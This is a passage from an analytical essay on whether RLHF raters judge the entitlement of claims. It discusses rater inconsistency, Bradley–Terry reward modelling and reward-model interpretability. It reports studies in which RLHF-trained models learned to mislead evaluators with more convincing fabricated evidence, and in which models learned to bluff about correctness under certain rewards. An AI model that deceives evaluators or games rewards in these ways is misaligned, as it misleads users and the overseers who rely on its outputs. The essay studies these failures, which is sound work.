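If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training on their approval may produce wrong answers that are harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing each model's output before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, 35 people recruited through Upwork saw a passage of several thousand words, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer. In the other, ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

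The researchers measured how often people approved wrong outputs. For the passages, this rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, though the reward there was for passing two simple tests meant to imitate how people check code. The models' accuracy barely improved. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness, people approved far fewer of their mistakes, so the increase seems to have come from basing rewards on imitations of human checking, not from reinforcement learning in general.

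Readers' comments help to explain the change. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but readers found the later inventions, including some made-up statistics, more convincing. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, the models still gave wrong answers but argued for them more consistently. Readers counted contradictions against an answer, so they were doing some of what the test of consequences requires.

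*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that someone has to check the references to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced. Checking takes a lot of work, and developers skip it when they collect preferences. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage on screen, but three minutes was too short to read all of it carefully.

### What a mistake presupposes

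These results could suggest that ratings have little to do with entitlement, but they can also be read as showing that raters judge entitlement badly, which still requires judging it. A juror who believes a smooth, lying witness has still judged whether the defendant is guilty, and her verdict is a mistake only because there was a right answer. Similarly, a rater's approval can be false only if approving an answer means treating it as correct. A diner who picks the soup can't approve it falsely, because she is only expressing a preference.

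The reply proves less than it seems to, because the standard may be only the researcher's. A dietitian could call the soup a mistake because of the salt, but the diner was not judging nutrition. An error shows that a rater was applying a standard only if she had accepted that standard or been asked to apply it. Wen and colleagues asked people which answer was correct and paid them more for getting it right, and Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, so the reply works for both groups. It is weaker for the preferences Zhou and colleagues counted, because annotators who chose the better text overall could have noticed that a hedge was justified and still preferred the other text. It hardly applies to Chatbot Arena visitors, whom nobody asked to judge accuracy.

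Most of these experiments also count errors about truth, but a speaker can be entitled to a false claim if good evidence misled her. Truth and entitlement nearly coincide in the passage task, because the correct answer is the one the passage supports. The two can differ when crowdworkers judge facts with no source in front of them.

Raters are in one respect worse placed to judge than jurors. A juror hears both sides and discusses the evidence with others, while a rater may have only a few minutes alone with one side's argument. A juror who ignored the evidence and voted according to the witness's manner would still have given a verdict on guilt, but she would have had no right to give it. A rater who approves A as accurate because it sounds sure is in much the same position. Her verdict is about A's claim, but it is a commitment without entitlement, which is the fault she should have found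 in A.

### Separating misjudgment from a liking for confidence

Giving raters better ways to judge entitlement should change their ratings if they are misjudging it, but not much if they like confidence for its own sake. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this distinction for length. Raters may simply like longer answers, or they may use "longer is better" as a rule when they find the content hard to assess or are too tired to try.

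The test of grounds already compares verdicts given with and without the drug label. A researcher could also give raters anywhere from two minutes to an hour, and show the same answers to pharmacists. If far fewer people chose A once they had the label, many of those who chose it without the label had probably misjudged it. A pharmacist who knows about the interaction and still prefers A must be giving weight to something else. The researcher could also ask everyone who chose A whether its claim has support, to separate those who misjudged the claim from those who chose A despite thinking it unsupported.

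Existing experiments provide some of this evidence. The GopherCite results show that sources matter to people told to judge support. The evidence on time is less clear. Small groups of readers with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' passage questions, which suggests that time helps, but those readers faced no misleading argument. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. The researchers did not vary expertise or the time limit.

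Giving raters more time does not by itself protect users who read quickly. One of the reward models for the passage task had learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and the model trained with it still misled readers who had three minutes.

Another approach is to collect ratings after the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. When the simulated customer gave its rating straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the simulated customer first saw how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and the purchases improved. Liang and colleagues also report better results for this method in a study with people.

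A person who lowers her rating after seeing the outcome shows that her first rating was wrong by a standard she accepts. But outcomes are an imperfect guide to entitlement. A user who takes one ibuprofen tablet because of A and feels fine may rate A higher the next day, although A is no better supported. It would be better to show her the ibuprofen label than the outcome.

Developers could also give raters an "unsure" option, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends along with realistic time limits and pay that does not penalise careful work, because a forced choice may not express any preference. The option would also help to show whether raters are judging support or only reporting what they like. A rater who knows nothing about lisinopril has good reason to choose "unsure" if she is trying to judge whether A is supported, but would seldom need to if she is only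 saying which answer she likes.

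## Raters who contradict themselves

A rater who has no "unsure" button must choose A or B even if she has no view about either. Her choice then reflects neither a judgment of the answers nor a preference between them, but it looks like any other choice. One way to detect such choices is to ask her again. If she chooses B on Monday and A on Friday without new information, she may never have had a view.

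Survey researchers found this problem decades ago. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated, which suggested that many of them had no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which is that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so the way a researcher asks affects the result. For example, someone may choose one bet over another and then put a higher dollar value on the bet she turned down.

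### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to people who rate AI answers. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Developers should discard it or give it less weight.
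- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot, and that might differ if something else caught her attention. It carries some information, but developers should ask the question better.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or not reading the answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values or likes, even if her view is not yet settled. Developers can use it for training.

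To tell these apart, a developer would check whether a rater's responses stay the same when they should. He could show her the two answers about lisinopril again a week later, reword the user's question without changing its meaning, or swap the positions of A and B. The score for each check is the proportion of repeats on which she gives the same response, or a response within about 15 points on a 100-point scale. A rater who tossed a coin would agree with herself about half the time, so a score near 0.5 when she sees the same answers again later suggests non-attitudes. Responses that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. The developer could also compare her responses to different questions that involve the same value, such as caution about medicines.

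### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Preference datasets rarely include repeats, but PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed, contains some. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person rated very similar material twice, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or about 20%, but an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or about 55%, at the same similarity threshold, so the true rate is hard to state. Even the smaller count probably overstates inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and a person who scores two different replies to the same question 20 points apart may think one is better.

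The researchers then examined the 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified each case by hand, considering the topic, the quality of the response and how the scores varied.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
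| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases do not show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could think of a preference a rater might plausibly have had. They could think of none about greetings and thanks, so they called all 18 such cases non-attitudes, but a rater could find "Hi there!" charming one day and pointless the next. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

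The scheme also has no category for a mistaken judgment. One rater gave the same accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) scores of 89 and 15. The researchers call this a non-attitude because nothing about the answer's quality explains the drop. But she may have been judging whether the answer was true and got it wrong the second time. The researchers themselves say that the score of 1 for the reply that repeated the user's words "correctly identifies" the failure. Merely disliking a reply cannot correctly identify anything, so they are treating that score as a judgment.

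### Judgments of harm in PluriHarms

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful users' prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not rate chatbots' answers. Since nobody rated the same prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was worse in each of the other four. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request worded differently. On the other four pairs, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one in 7.9% of responses.

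It is sometimes doubtful that the paired prompts are equivalent. One prompt asked which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, and its pair asked where the chief executive went to college, but raters mostly scored these two alike. Big differences were most common on the reactor pair, where the equivalence is more convincing. Of the people who rated both reactor prompts, 24.2% gave them scores more than 30 points apart.

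To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within the theme) ÷ (average variance of equally many of her scores picked at random)

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. Raters below the median, whom they count as more consistent, scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. They also repeatedly drew groups of five raters, either from everyone or from one half, and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that excluding the less consistent raters flipped this verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

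Both results are easy to misread. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, though the abstract describes them as a shift that filtering produces. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdicts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% figure may combine both groups, because 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. The filter removes half the raters, not just a few extreme ones.

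More importantly, the ratio does not measure whether a rater contradicted herself. A rater might give 5 to a question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and 95 to a question about how much ibuprofen would kill someone. If both questions fall under one theme, her scores within it vary widely, even though she has drawn a sensible distinction. A rater who gave both questions 95 would count as more consistent. This could help explain why the supposedly consistent raters were also stricter.

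Ghafouri and colleagues use this finding against the view that inconsistencies average out. They argue that random errors would cancel, but these inconsistencies lean towards leniency. The ratio only weakly supports this argument. They have a better answer to people who would add more detailed noise to the statistical model. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A, but if she had no preference, the model has nothing to estimate. They respond to the objection that raters were inattentive by saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

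### When a reversal is a mistake

If a rater says on Monday that answer A is accurate and on Friday that it is not, she was mistaken on one of those days, because whether the two medicines interact did not change in between. Her verdicts are incompatible in Brandom's sense, so anyone keeping score of her commitments can ask which one she stands by, and she cannot properly answer "both". Preferences differ in this respect, since a diner who likes soup on Monday and salad on Friday has changed his taste without either report being wrong.

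But a rater can reverse a judgment without contradicting herself. If she reads the drug label on Wednesday, she may have been entitled both to accept A by default on Monday and to reject it on Friday. If two answers are equally good and she has to pick one, she can pick each in turn without being wrong about either. Scores of 87 and 54 conflict only if the numbers have a fixed meaning. Stated preferences are less clear, since a rater who says she prefers cautious answers and then chooses a reassuring one may have broken her commitment or changed her mind.

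People can give inconsistent answers even when asked what should happen, just as they might when asked what they like. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people saw the same six pairs of patients, mixed with other pairs, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the three pairs where participants disagreed with one another, they went against their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the easy pairs.

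Participants took longer over their unusual choices than their usual ones, so haste does not seem to explain the reversals. Reversals were more common when a participant's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent, in which case they did not contradict themselves. But they add that the patients would not be indifferent, and that wavering over who gets a kidney is more serious than wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. They are concerned about the consequences of acting on a whim, which are a reason to want a stable answer even if neither answer is incorrect.

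After each choice, participants had to confirm it or click "No, go back", which the researchers treated as a sign that the participant saw the choice as a mistake. Participants clicked "No, go back" in fewer than 2% of trials. But the option appeared immediately after the choice, without showing what they had chosen in earlier sessions. Participants could therefore use it to correct an accidental click, but it gave them no chance to notice and resolve a contradiction.

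### Whether raters correct themselves

Raters who treat their own reversals as mistakes to correct are acting as if they had been making judgments. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this directly. It concerns what follows from a sentence, the kind of relation Brandom uses to explain commitment. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, with everyone's explanations mixed together and the names removed.

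Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. One explanation that was rejected concerned a pair of sentences about the price of a newspaper. The first said that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second said that it could be as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because the first sentence gave a price of 5 or 6 cents. Two others had pointed out that it gave only the lowest possible price. When the first annotator reviewed her explanation alongside theirs, she rejected it, although two colleagues accepted it. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (where 1 is perfect) when the researchers counted only labels upheld by the annotators who gave them.

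Weber-Genzel and colleagues define a label as an error if the annotators who gave it uphold none of their explanations for it. But an annotator could have been right the first time and wrong the second. She may also not have recognised the explanation as hers, in which case she didn't knowingly take anything back. Still, she had a reason to assess, and a change of taste is a poor explanation for rejecting it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead treats the two rounds as repeated measurements, from which one can estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators differ. One can then describe how much the verdicts vary without deciding that anyone made a mistake.

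Annotators also revise their labels when they see what someone else thinks is correct. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainees labelled messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then saw reference labels and revised their own. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. *DeliChess* warns that the final figure shows only how far trainees responded to the reference. Some may have recognised a mistake, and others may have copied the expected label.

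Giving a reason for a label does not seem to be enough to make it more accurate. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes earlier crowdsourcing experiments in which accuracy generally improved when workers justified their labels and then reconsidered them. In another experiment, asking only for justifications did not improve accuracy. Discussion between workers also produced accurate labels, but took more time and money.

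Raters may even justify a reply they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One had chosen an account of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but was shown a reply stating that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this reply for its "specific and accurate information".

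Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so. They saw only one reply at that stage and may have trusted the page. Language models judged their comments, counting a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. In the experiment as a whole, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a rater's explanation as the reason for her click. A rater who chose B could be shown A and write that it answers the question clearly. She would be using a standard to defend a verdict she never gave, and a developer would learn nothing from her explanation about why she had chosen B.

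### Stable tastes and stable mistakes

Some raters hardly contradict themselves. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on form, on meaning and overall. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

Such stability cannot show that a rater is judging commitment and entitlement, because a rater who always chooses the shorter answer is also consistent. Nor does it show that a judgment is right. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (agreement with oneself over time), reproducibility (agreement with others) and accuracy (agreement with a given standard). A rater who wrongly believes that lisinopril and ibuprofen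 do not interact will choose A every time she sees the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that their checks would miss someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

Inconsistency doesn't rule out judgment either, since a doctor who reads the same scan differently on two days has still made two diagnoses. Showing a rater both of her verdicts and asking her to explain them would be more informative. She was probably reporting a preference if she says she was in a different mood. But if she looks up the interaction and withdraws her choice of A, she has treated that choice as a claim that could be wrong. None of these studies did this with people rating chatbot answers.

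The difference affects what developers should do when a rater contradicts herself. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and excluding or reviewing raters who are too inconsistent. Excluding a rater makes sense if she has no view. But if she was judging whether A is true, one of her two verdicts is correct, and a developer who discards both loses the correct one. He could instead give her the drug label and ask her to decide again.

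## Turning a verdict into a single reward number

Suppose a rater wavers between the two answers, then reads the lisinopril label and settles on B. She now has grounds for her verdict, but the developer may receive only a record that B beat A. The developer usually combines that record with thousands of others to fit the reward model, then uses the reward model's scores, known as scalar rewards, to train the language model.

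### From votes to a gap in reward

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, r. A rater's chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

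P(B over A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(B) − r(A)

This is the logistic function of the gap. The chance is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. If three of four raters choose B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the corresponding gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The developer finds such gaps by adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the model must also fit many other pairs, its gap for this one may only come close to 1.10.

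The votes determine only the difference between the answers' rewards. Rewards of 1.10 for B and 0 for A predict the same choices as 101.10 and 100, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change the predictions. So no particular reward means that an answer is good enough to give. If both answers made unsupported claims, one could still score 1.10 higher than the other, and the developer could not tell from the rewards that the winner's claims were unsupported.

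The gap also doesn't depend on why the raters chose B, because the formula has no term for their reasons. Three raters might read the label, find A's claim unjustified and choose B, while a fourth chooses A because it is brief. In another group of four, who know nothing about medicines, three might choose B because they dislike A's curt tone, while the fourth chooses A. Both groups split three to one, so the fitted gap is 1.10 in both, even though most of the first group judged a claim and most of the second reacted to tone.

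The Bradley–Terry model also has no term for severity. As *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes, it gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. Three raters who slightly prefer B's wording produce the same gap in reward as three who prefer B because they fear that A could put a patient in hospital.

The model also puts every reason for a preference on one scale. Suppose a third answer, C, says "I don't know whether they interact, so ask a pharmacist," and three of four raters choose A over C because A at least answers the question. Because the Bradley–Terry model adds the gaps between scores, it has to predict that B would beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or in 90% of comparisons. Raters may prefer B to A because B has better support, and they prefer A to C because A is more direct, but the model adds the two gaps as if they measured the same thing.

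### From the gap to the model's answers

In the second step, the developer trains the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (departure from the starting model)

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model might end up giving the same few high-scoring answers every time. The problem has an exact solution, which training in practice only approximates:

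new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the question add up to 1.

With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of B over A by e^(1.10 ÷ 0.5), which is about 9. If the starting model gives only these two answers, and gives A twice as often as B, the odds of B over A rise from 1:2 to 9:2. A's share falls from 67% to 18%, so some users would still read that the medicines do not interact.

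No finite reward can exclude A, because e raised to any power is greater than zero. To make A appear only once in a million answers, the developer would need a gap of about 7.25, which corresponds to roughly 1,400 raters choosing B for each one who chooses A. Lowering β would be easier. At a β of 0.1, the original gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by 59,049. But a lower β magnifies every gap, whether raters were responding to evidence or to tone.

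Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training. This let them train the language model directly on the votes, a method they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). With three votes to one and β at 0.5, the language model fits the votes best when the odds of B over A have risen ninefold, as before. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it does not record the raters' reasons either. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under certain conditions, but it also assumes a hidden reward behind the raters' choices.

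### A cost in place of a prohibition

A rule against unsupported medical claims would exclude A however well written it was. A reward model only lowers A's score, and good style can raise it again. Suppose the model has learned to subtract 1.10 for an unsupported claim like A's, add 0.6 for a friendly opening and add 0.9 for a clear layout. If the language model rewrites A with both improvements but keeps the claim that the label contradicts, the new version scores 0.4 more than a plain B. The formula predicts that 60% of raters would choose the rewritten A. Training multiplies its odds over B by about 2.2 with β at 0.5, and by about 55 with β at 0.1.

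These amounts are invented, but wording alone can produce large gaps in reward. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that scored plain openings nearly six points above hedged ones, although neither kind went on to name a city.

The developer could increase the penalty for unsupported claims, but too large a penalty leads to other mistakes. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to say whether a computer program was correct. A model could call the program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker can confirm, or call the program correct, which no test can confirm. The reward was r for a confirmed bug and b for every "correct", even on buggy programs, where that answer was a bluff.

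If a fraction p of a model's bug reports pass the check, honesty about buggy programs earns more reward on average than bluffing when p × r is greater than b, where r is the reward for a confirmed bug and b is the reward for a bluff. For one model, p was 0.735 before this training, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. None of the researchers' runs above this threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. But when they set p × r at three times b, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The reward came from a program instead of raters, but it was also a single number. The relative sizes of the rewards determined whether the models learned to bluff, even though a higher reward doesn't make bluffing any more justified.

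### Bad claims and refusals to claim

Answer C is less useful than B, but it makes no claim about the interaction that could be unsupported. It must still get a reward on the same scale as A and B. When developers can check answers against a reference, they choose the numbers themselves and can treat refusals in different ways. The usual scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also gives 1 when the model openly expresses uncertainty. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a three-value scheme in which a wrong answer loses a point.

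| Scheme | Correct answer | Refusal to claim | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three values, as in *TIAR* | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the usual scheme, A and C score the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds a similar incentive in four common benchmarks, where attempting an answer never has a lower expected score than declining to give one.

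The second scheme scores a refusal differently from a false claim. One model trained with it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions on a factual knowledge test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But a refusal now scores as well as a correct answer, so C ties with B. To preserve the correct answers the starting model already gave, the researchers rely partly on the penalty for departing from that model.

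Three values can separate all three outcomes, but they make the choice to decline depend on the odds of being right. If a model has a chance p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats a refusal whenever p is above 0.5. A model with a 51% chance of being right about lisinopril would therefore score better on average by answering, though such odds don't entitle anyone to tell a patient that two medicines do not interact. Taking away nine points for a wrong answer would raise the threshold to 90%, but answering would still score better than declining at 91%.

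*TIAR* instead varies the reward for declining to answer based on the model's success rate on that question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. This is closer to entitlement, which on Brandom's account can rest on reliability. But an attempt still earns the same reward whether it comes from good evidence or a lucky guess.

### The reward as a function of the whole text

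The strongest reply is that a reward need not be a sum of separate parts. A reward model processes the question and the complete answer before it produces a number. In principle, it could add nothing for a friendly opening when the claim that follows has no support, in which case making A friendlier would not raise its reward.

Raters' reasons can also affect the reward through their other choices. The two groups of four agreed about A and B, but they would disagree about a more charming version of A. The raters who had read the label would still reject it, while those who only disliked A's tone might choose it. A reward model that predicted the first group's choices well over thousands of pairs would have to give unsupported claims lower scores, however they sounded. Its scores could then follow entitlement closely, even though each is a single number.

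Another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggests this can matter a great deal. They trained models on puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. In one version, the model received a reward for answering "does not follow" only if it also gave a valid list of everything that does follow. The other version ignored the list and gave the reward at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate, so the two rewards had the same average at the start. When the rewards were set slightly too low to favour honesty, all four runs with the checked reward recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four with the random reward collapsed into bluffing. Both rewards were single numbers, but only the first depended on the grounds the model gave.

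A checker can confirm a list in a logic puzzle, but a reward model trained on raters' choices is less certain to respond to support in the same way. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for something close to this by having the same language model write a correct answer and one with a subtle error, then checking whether reward models reject the error whatever the style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes factual questions on which a reward model should give the accurate answer the highest of four scores. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues report that eight openly available reward models scored between 62.7 and 80.8 on these questions, where guessing would earn about 25. The models were clearly sensitive to accuracy, but *RewardBench 2* suggests that reward models detect errors more easily when a language model was told to make them than when they occur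 naturally.

Raters' choices also don't fully determine what a reward model learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained from different starting models favoured different values, even when the source and quantity of the preference data were controlled. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed sharply even between models from the same developer, and the models overvalued common words. This is Brandom's gerrymandering problem in practice, because many different reward functions fit the same record of choices. Even if all of a developer's raters carefully judged whether claims were supported, the reward model could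 still extend the pattern of their choices to new answers in some other way.

### What reward models respond to internally

A reward model may process a good deal of information before it produces a score for an answer. One of the two reward models that Nadaf (2026) studied in *reward-lens* ends with an internal state of 4,096 numbers for each answer. Its reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant.

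Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose internal state is easier to interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. To compute the reward, the model multiplies each active feature's strength by its weight and adds the results. Features that respond to calculations or ethical considerations had positive weights, while features that respond to offensive language or harmful advice had negative ones. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature, the rewards for preferred answers to safety questions rose and other rewards hardly changed.

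So a reward can depend on much more than a general impression of quality. But the weighted sum lets features offset one another, as style offset the missing support in the rewritten A. The features Zhang and colleagues describe mostly identify kinds of content, so an answer full of calculations may activate the calculation feature whether or not the calculations are right. The descriptions may also make the features seem simpler than they are, because GPT-4o, a language model, wrote them from examples of text that activated each feature.

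A component that appears to lower A's score may not be what lowers it. Nadaf's *reward-lens* compares how much each component appears to add to the reward with how much the reward changes when the component's activity is swapped between a preferred and a rejected answer. If the two measures ranked components the same way, their correlation would be 1, but it averaged −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other.

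*One Bias After Another* reported that reward models penalise hedged answers, but that this bias can be reduced. The researchers compared each model's internal states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed the average difference from the state before the model calculated a reward. Before this change, the models gave higher rewards to direct answers even when the answers were wrong. Afterwards, all five gave higher rewards to direct answers on questions where they ranked the correct answer highest, and to hedged answers where they did not. Their internal states therefore seem to have contained some information about when a confident claim was warranted, which the bias had obscured.

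The same method failed for agreement with the user. The researchers could not reduce the reward for agreeing with mistaken users without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or causing other problems. Even on questions where a model gave the correct answer the highest reward when the user made no suggestion, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time across the five models.

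### Whether sensitivity amounts to representation

A pharmacy computer that beeps whenever a prescription combines lisinopril with ibuprofen is sensitive to the interaction without representing anyone as lacking entitlement to a claim. A reward model might similarly give A a low score because similar sentences lost many comparisons. To say that the model represents entitlement, we would want evidence of an internal state that changes with the grounds for a claim and affects how the model scores what follows from that claim.

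A researcher could easily test the first half of this on the running example by adding the label to the prompt and measuring whether the gap between B and A widens from 1.10. The votes determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so she can compare the gaps across the two prompts, but comparing A's score alone would mean little. She could then replace the label with an equally official document about another medicine, which should not have the same effect. For the second half, she could check whether the label also lowers the score of an answer that uses A to conclude that an elderly patient needs no extra kidney tests. If the same internal state changed for unsupported claims about history or law, the case for representation would be stronger.

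*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, each a feature that a small edit could add or remove. It also distinguishes shortcuts, such as confidence or length, from real improvements, such as correctness, though correctness is still different from entitlement.

Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal state. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the state represents. A successful probe for unsupported claims would therefore not by itself show that the model represents those claims as unsupported.

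Some reward models write reasons before giving a verdict, which seems to show more directly what the verdict is based on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for "Tips", and the experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first left out the name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response, but o3 matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini praised features such as emojis and clear labels and matched none. On average, even the best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

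When Wang and colleagues trained a model to judge responses, they multiplied its score for the right verdict by its score for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons received zero. The match with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%. A single reward number can therefore reflect reasons as well as verdicts, provided that someone has collected the reasons. Written reasons may still not have produced the verdict, just as people in Wu's experiment defended replies they had rejected.

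Even if a reward model represented entitlement, the language model would receive only its scores and might learn something else from them. The language model might also represent the right answer and give the wrong one. After one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff on the logic puzzles, a probe they had fitted before the training could still recover the true answer from the model's internal state. Similarly, a language model could represent that lisinopril and ibuprofen interact and still give answer A, because A received the higher reward.

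## Combining raters who disagree

Developers fit a reward model to the verdicts of dozens or even thousands of raters, who often disagree. If each rater has judged whether an answer's claims are justified, the combined score still may not be the judgment of the whole group, because combining verdicts can produce a result that no member accepts, or even one that no consistent person could accept.

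### Consistent raters with an inconsistent majority

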